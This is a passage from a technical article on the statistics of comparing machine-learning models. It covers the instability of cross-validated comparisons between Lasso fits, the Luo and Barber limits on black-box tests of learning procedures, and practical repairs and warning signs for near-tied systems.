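The irrelevant inputs cause the problem. The least-squares coefficient of such an input varies around zero by about 1/√n, which is also the size of the threshold λ/n. If the coefficient is above the threshold, the two fits differ by 1/n in that coefficient. If it is below, both fits set it to zero and do not differ at all. Replacing one training example moves the coefficient by about 1/n, so the chance of crossing the threshold is about

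(1/n) / (1/√n) = 1/√n.

A crossing changes the difference between the fits by about 1/n, so the squared change is about 1/n². Multiplying this by the chance of a crossing, which is about 1/√n, gives a γ of about 1/n^2.5.

The inputs with real effects almost never cross the threshold, so their coefficients differ by 1/n in nearly every training set, which makes σ² about 1/n². The irrelevant inputs add nothing to σ², because their coefficients are positive as often as negative and average to zero. The ratio r is therefore about n × n^(−2.5) / n^(−2) = √n.

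### How often the intervals miss

The simulations ran ten-fold cross-validation on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, with 50,000 simulated datasets per setting. Four of the ten inputs had an effect. Intervals for the error of one system had accurate coverage even at moderate sample sizes, but intervals for the difference between two systems contained the true value too rarely even in very large samples. The same happened when an inner round of cross-validation chose the penalty.

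Bayle and colleagues plot the coverage as curves. A large-sample calculation for the same ten inputs, with λ = √n, gives the approximate coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Standard deviation of the noise | One system | Difference, using the exact σ² | Difference, using s² from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 82% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 65% | 85% |

The last column is better because s² overestimates σ² here, which partly makes up for the missing variance. But s² still omits the covariance between folds, which arises because each example tests one pair of models and helps train all the others. The shortfall grows with more folds. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the true variance is about 1.3 times the estimate with five folds, 1.4 times with ten and 2.4 times with 100.

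With 100,000 examples and the same noise, the expected errors of the two fits differ by less than a millionth of the noise variance. No laboratory would choose between the fits because of such a small difference, but a laboratory might report a "significant improvement" that the data do not support.

### Comparisons that stay stable

Ridge regression also shrinks its coefficients, but smoothly and without setting any to zero. In simulations of two ridge fits with slightly different penalties, σ² shrank as 1/n² and γ as 1/n⁴, so r shrank as 1/n and the paired interval worked. The interval also worked for soft-thresholding when every input had a real effect, but a single irrelevant input makes soft-thresholding unstable. Comparisons of clearly different systems are less prone to this problem because σ² does not approach zero.

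Bayle and colleagues advise users to verify relative stability before relying on cross-validation to compare models. This is hard to do with one dataset, since their own estimates of γ and σ² used one to five million simulated repetitions per setting. They leave open which easily checked conditions would guarantee a stable comparison and whether relative instability always makes the interval invalid.

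### Limits on comparing learning procedures

The paired interval is for the difference in performance within each pair of models, averaged over the ten pairs fitted in one run. Someone who publishes a new learning procedure usually wants to make the stronger claim that it has a lower expected risk than its rival. Luo and Barber (2024) prove in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that no test can reliably establish this for every possible learner without far more data than one training set.

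Their result covers every "black-box" test, meaning one that may run the two procedures as often as it likes, on real, resampled or simulated data, but cannot inspect their code. Let N be the number of examples available, n the training size of interest, α the permitted false-positive rate and Δ the true advantage of the better procedure. Let Δ_max be the largest possible advantage of any fixed model over another. If the test keeps its false-positive rate at or below α for all procedures and data sources, then, apart from a small correction when N is large,

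power ≤ α × (1 + Δ/Δ_max)^(N/n).

With 1,000 photographs, a training size of 900, a true advantage of two points and a Δ_max of 1, the power is at most about 5%, hardly better than rejecting at random. Even if B were always right and A always wrong, the power could be at most 11%. To reach 80% power at a two-point advantage, N would have to be at least 140 times n, or about 126,000 photographs, and a real test might need more.

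The limit arises because a collection can easily lack a rare kind of photograph that affects which procedure is better. Suppose a procedure B′ behaves exactly like B unless its training set contains such a photograph, in which case its model is always wrong and A's is always right. If one photograph in 45,000 is of this kind, about 2% of training sets of 900 contain one, which is enough to cancel B's two-point advantage. But a collection of 1,000 photographs has a 98% chance of containing none. The laboratory then sees identical results from B and B′, so a test that rarely finds B′ better than A must also rarely find B better.

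Better resampling cannot remove the limit. Luo and Barber show that, for testing whether a single procedure's error rate is below a threshold, a very wasteful test is already nearly optimal. This test splits the data into separate batches of n + 1 examples, then trains on n examples from each batch and tests on the remaining one.

The theorem is consistent with the simulations in which corrected tests had acceptable false-positive rates, because ordinary learners rarely behave like B′. But it means that those rates depend on how the learners behave and cannot hold for all learners. Comparing two trained models is much easier, because it requires only a large enough test set that neither model has seen.

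### What a stability assumption can buy

Luo and Barber prove that the limit on power remains even if we assume moderate stability in an attempt to exclude procedures like B′ that a single photograph can ruin. They measure stability by the average change in loss when the laboratory removes one training example. If the assumption still allows changes of 2/n, the limit stays exactly the same. For 900 training photographs and a loss of 0 or 1, that means a changed result on about one test photograph in 450. The limit also holds under a similar assumption about the loss difference itself.

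Much stronger stability removes the limit, but only because all training sets then lead to models with nearly the same risk. If a learner has no random elements and removing one training photograph changes its result on one test photograph in 100,000, a trained model's risk is on average within 1.8 points of the expected risk. The laboratory could then compare two trained models and treat the result as a comparison of the training procedures, although a 1.8-point guarantee is too coarse to separate procedures that are nearly tied.

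Stability is also hard to demonstrate. Luo and Barber cite a result by Kim and Barber on the limits of black-box tests of stability. Experiments can provide evidence that a comparison is unstable, but showing that one is stable usually requires a mathematical argument about the learner.

### Repairs and tests for near-ties

One repair requires only that each system be stable on its own. The laboratory computes a 97.5% interval for each system's error. It subtracts the upper end of the second interval from the lower end of the first to get the lower limit of the difference, and the lower end of the second from the upper end of the first to get the upper limit. Bayle and colleagues prove that the resulting range contains the true difference at least 95% of the time in large samples. For classifiers with accuracies of 80% and 82% on 1,000 photographs, the range is −3.6 to 7.6 percentage points.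 In the Lasso example with 100,000 examples and a noise standard deviation of 1, the range would be about 60,000 times as wide as the paired interval. The method is valid, but its range is too wide to be useful when two systems nearly tie. Whether a tighter interval exists under the same assumption is an open question.

Using a single split avoids the dependence between folds. Once the laboratory has trained A and B, their loss differences on untouched test examples are independent, whether or not the systems are stable. Cecil and Mentch (2025) prove in *Model Class Selection* that a test based on the mean and standard deviation of these differences is valid in large samples, provided a few extreme differences do not dominate the variance. They build on recent sample-splitting tests by Takatsu and Kuchibhotla and by Kim and Ramdas. The drawbacks are a smaller test set and a conclusion that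 applies only to the two trained models.

Cecil and Mentch also let the user set a tolerance, the smallest improvement in error that counts as a difference. This is useful for near-ties, since the laboratory rarely needs to know which of two almost identical systems is ahead. Suppose A and B disagree on 1% of 1,000 fresh photographs and B is ahead by 0.3 points. The standard error is about 0.32 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 0.9. The laboratory cannot tell which system is better, but if it chose a tolerance of one point beforehand, it can treat the two as equivalent and install the cheaper one.

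Bayle lists the corrected test for repeated splits among the standard methods that have no guarantee of correctness. The correction depends only on the sizes of the training and test parts, so it widens the interval by the same factor whether the comparison is stable or unstable.

### Bootstrap comparisons

Resampling the differences from a cross-validation run gives the same standard error for their mean as the paired interval, s/√N, so it also omits the covariance between folds. The paired bootstrap for two finished models on a fresh test set does not have this problem, because it involves no folds.

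Bayle and colleagues did not test bootstraps that refit both systems, but the Lasso example gives a reason to doubt them. With a noise standard deviation of 1, an irrelevant input's coefficient exceeds the threshold in 32% of fresh datasets. In bootstrap samples, the coefficient varies around its estimate from the original data instead of around zero. If that estimate were one standard error from zero, the coefficient would exceed the threshold in about 52% of bootstrap samples. The refits would therefore give a wrong estimate of how often the two systems differ. Luo and Barber's limit also applies to refitting bootstraps, since they are black-box tests.

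### Signs of trouble

The easiest sign to check that a comparison may mislead is a very small number of disagreements. If A and B differ on only five of 1,000 photographs, the exact two-sided test cannot reach the 5% level even when B wins all five. Six wins out of six give a p-value of 0.03, but one changed prediction could raise it above 0.05. With a continuous loss, the equivalent sign is that the standard deviation of the differences between the two systems' losses is a tiny fraction of the standard deviation of either system's losses.

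It also matters whether the systems disagree on the same examples each time they are trained. The laboratory can train both systems on each of two separate halves of its training data and test both pairs of models on the same test set. The covariance between the two sets of differences estimates σ² at that training size. Suppose each pair disagrees on 20 of 1,000 photographs, but only four of these photographs are common to both pairs, with the same system correct both times. The variance of the differences is about 0.02 and the covariance about 0.004, so most of the apparent difference between A and B depends on the training sample.

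If the laboratory can simulate realistic data, it can also estimate r at two training sizes. Doubling the training size should roughly halve r for a comparison like the ridge example, but would increase r by about 40% in the Lasso example.

The comparison may also mislead if its verdict changes from one random partition to another. The laboratory should report how often B is significantly ahead across partitions, and not select the run with the clearest result. Averaging over more splits can still make the ranking more reliable, as Eve and colleagues found, even when no test can confirm which system is better.

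Finally, a few examples may produce most or all of the difference, especially with squared error. If B's total advantage over 1,000 examples is 12 units and three examples contribute 10 of them, the normal approximation behind the interval is doubtful. Sorting the differences by size and recomputing the mean without the largest few shows how much the mean depends on them. The laboratory should still report the result with all the examples, because those three may be the cases that matter in use.
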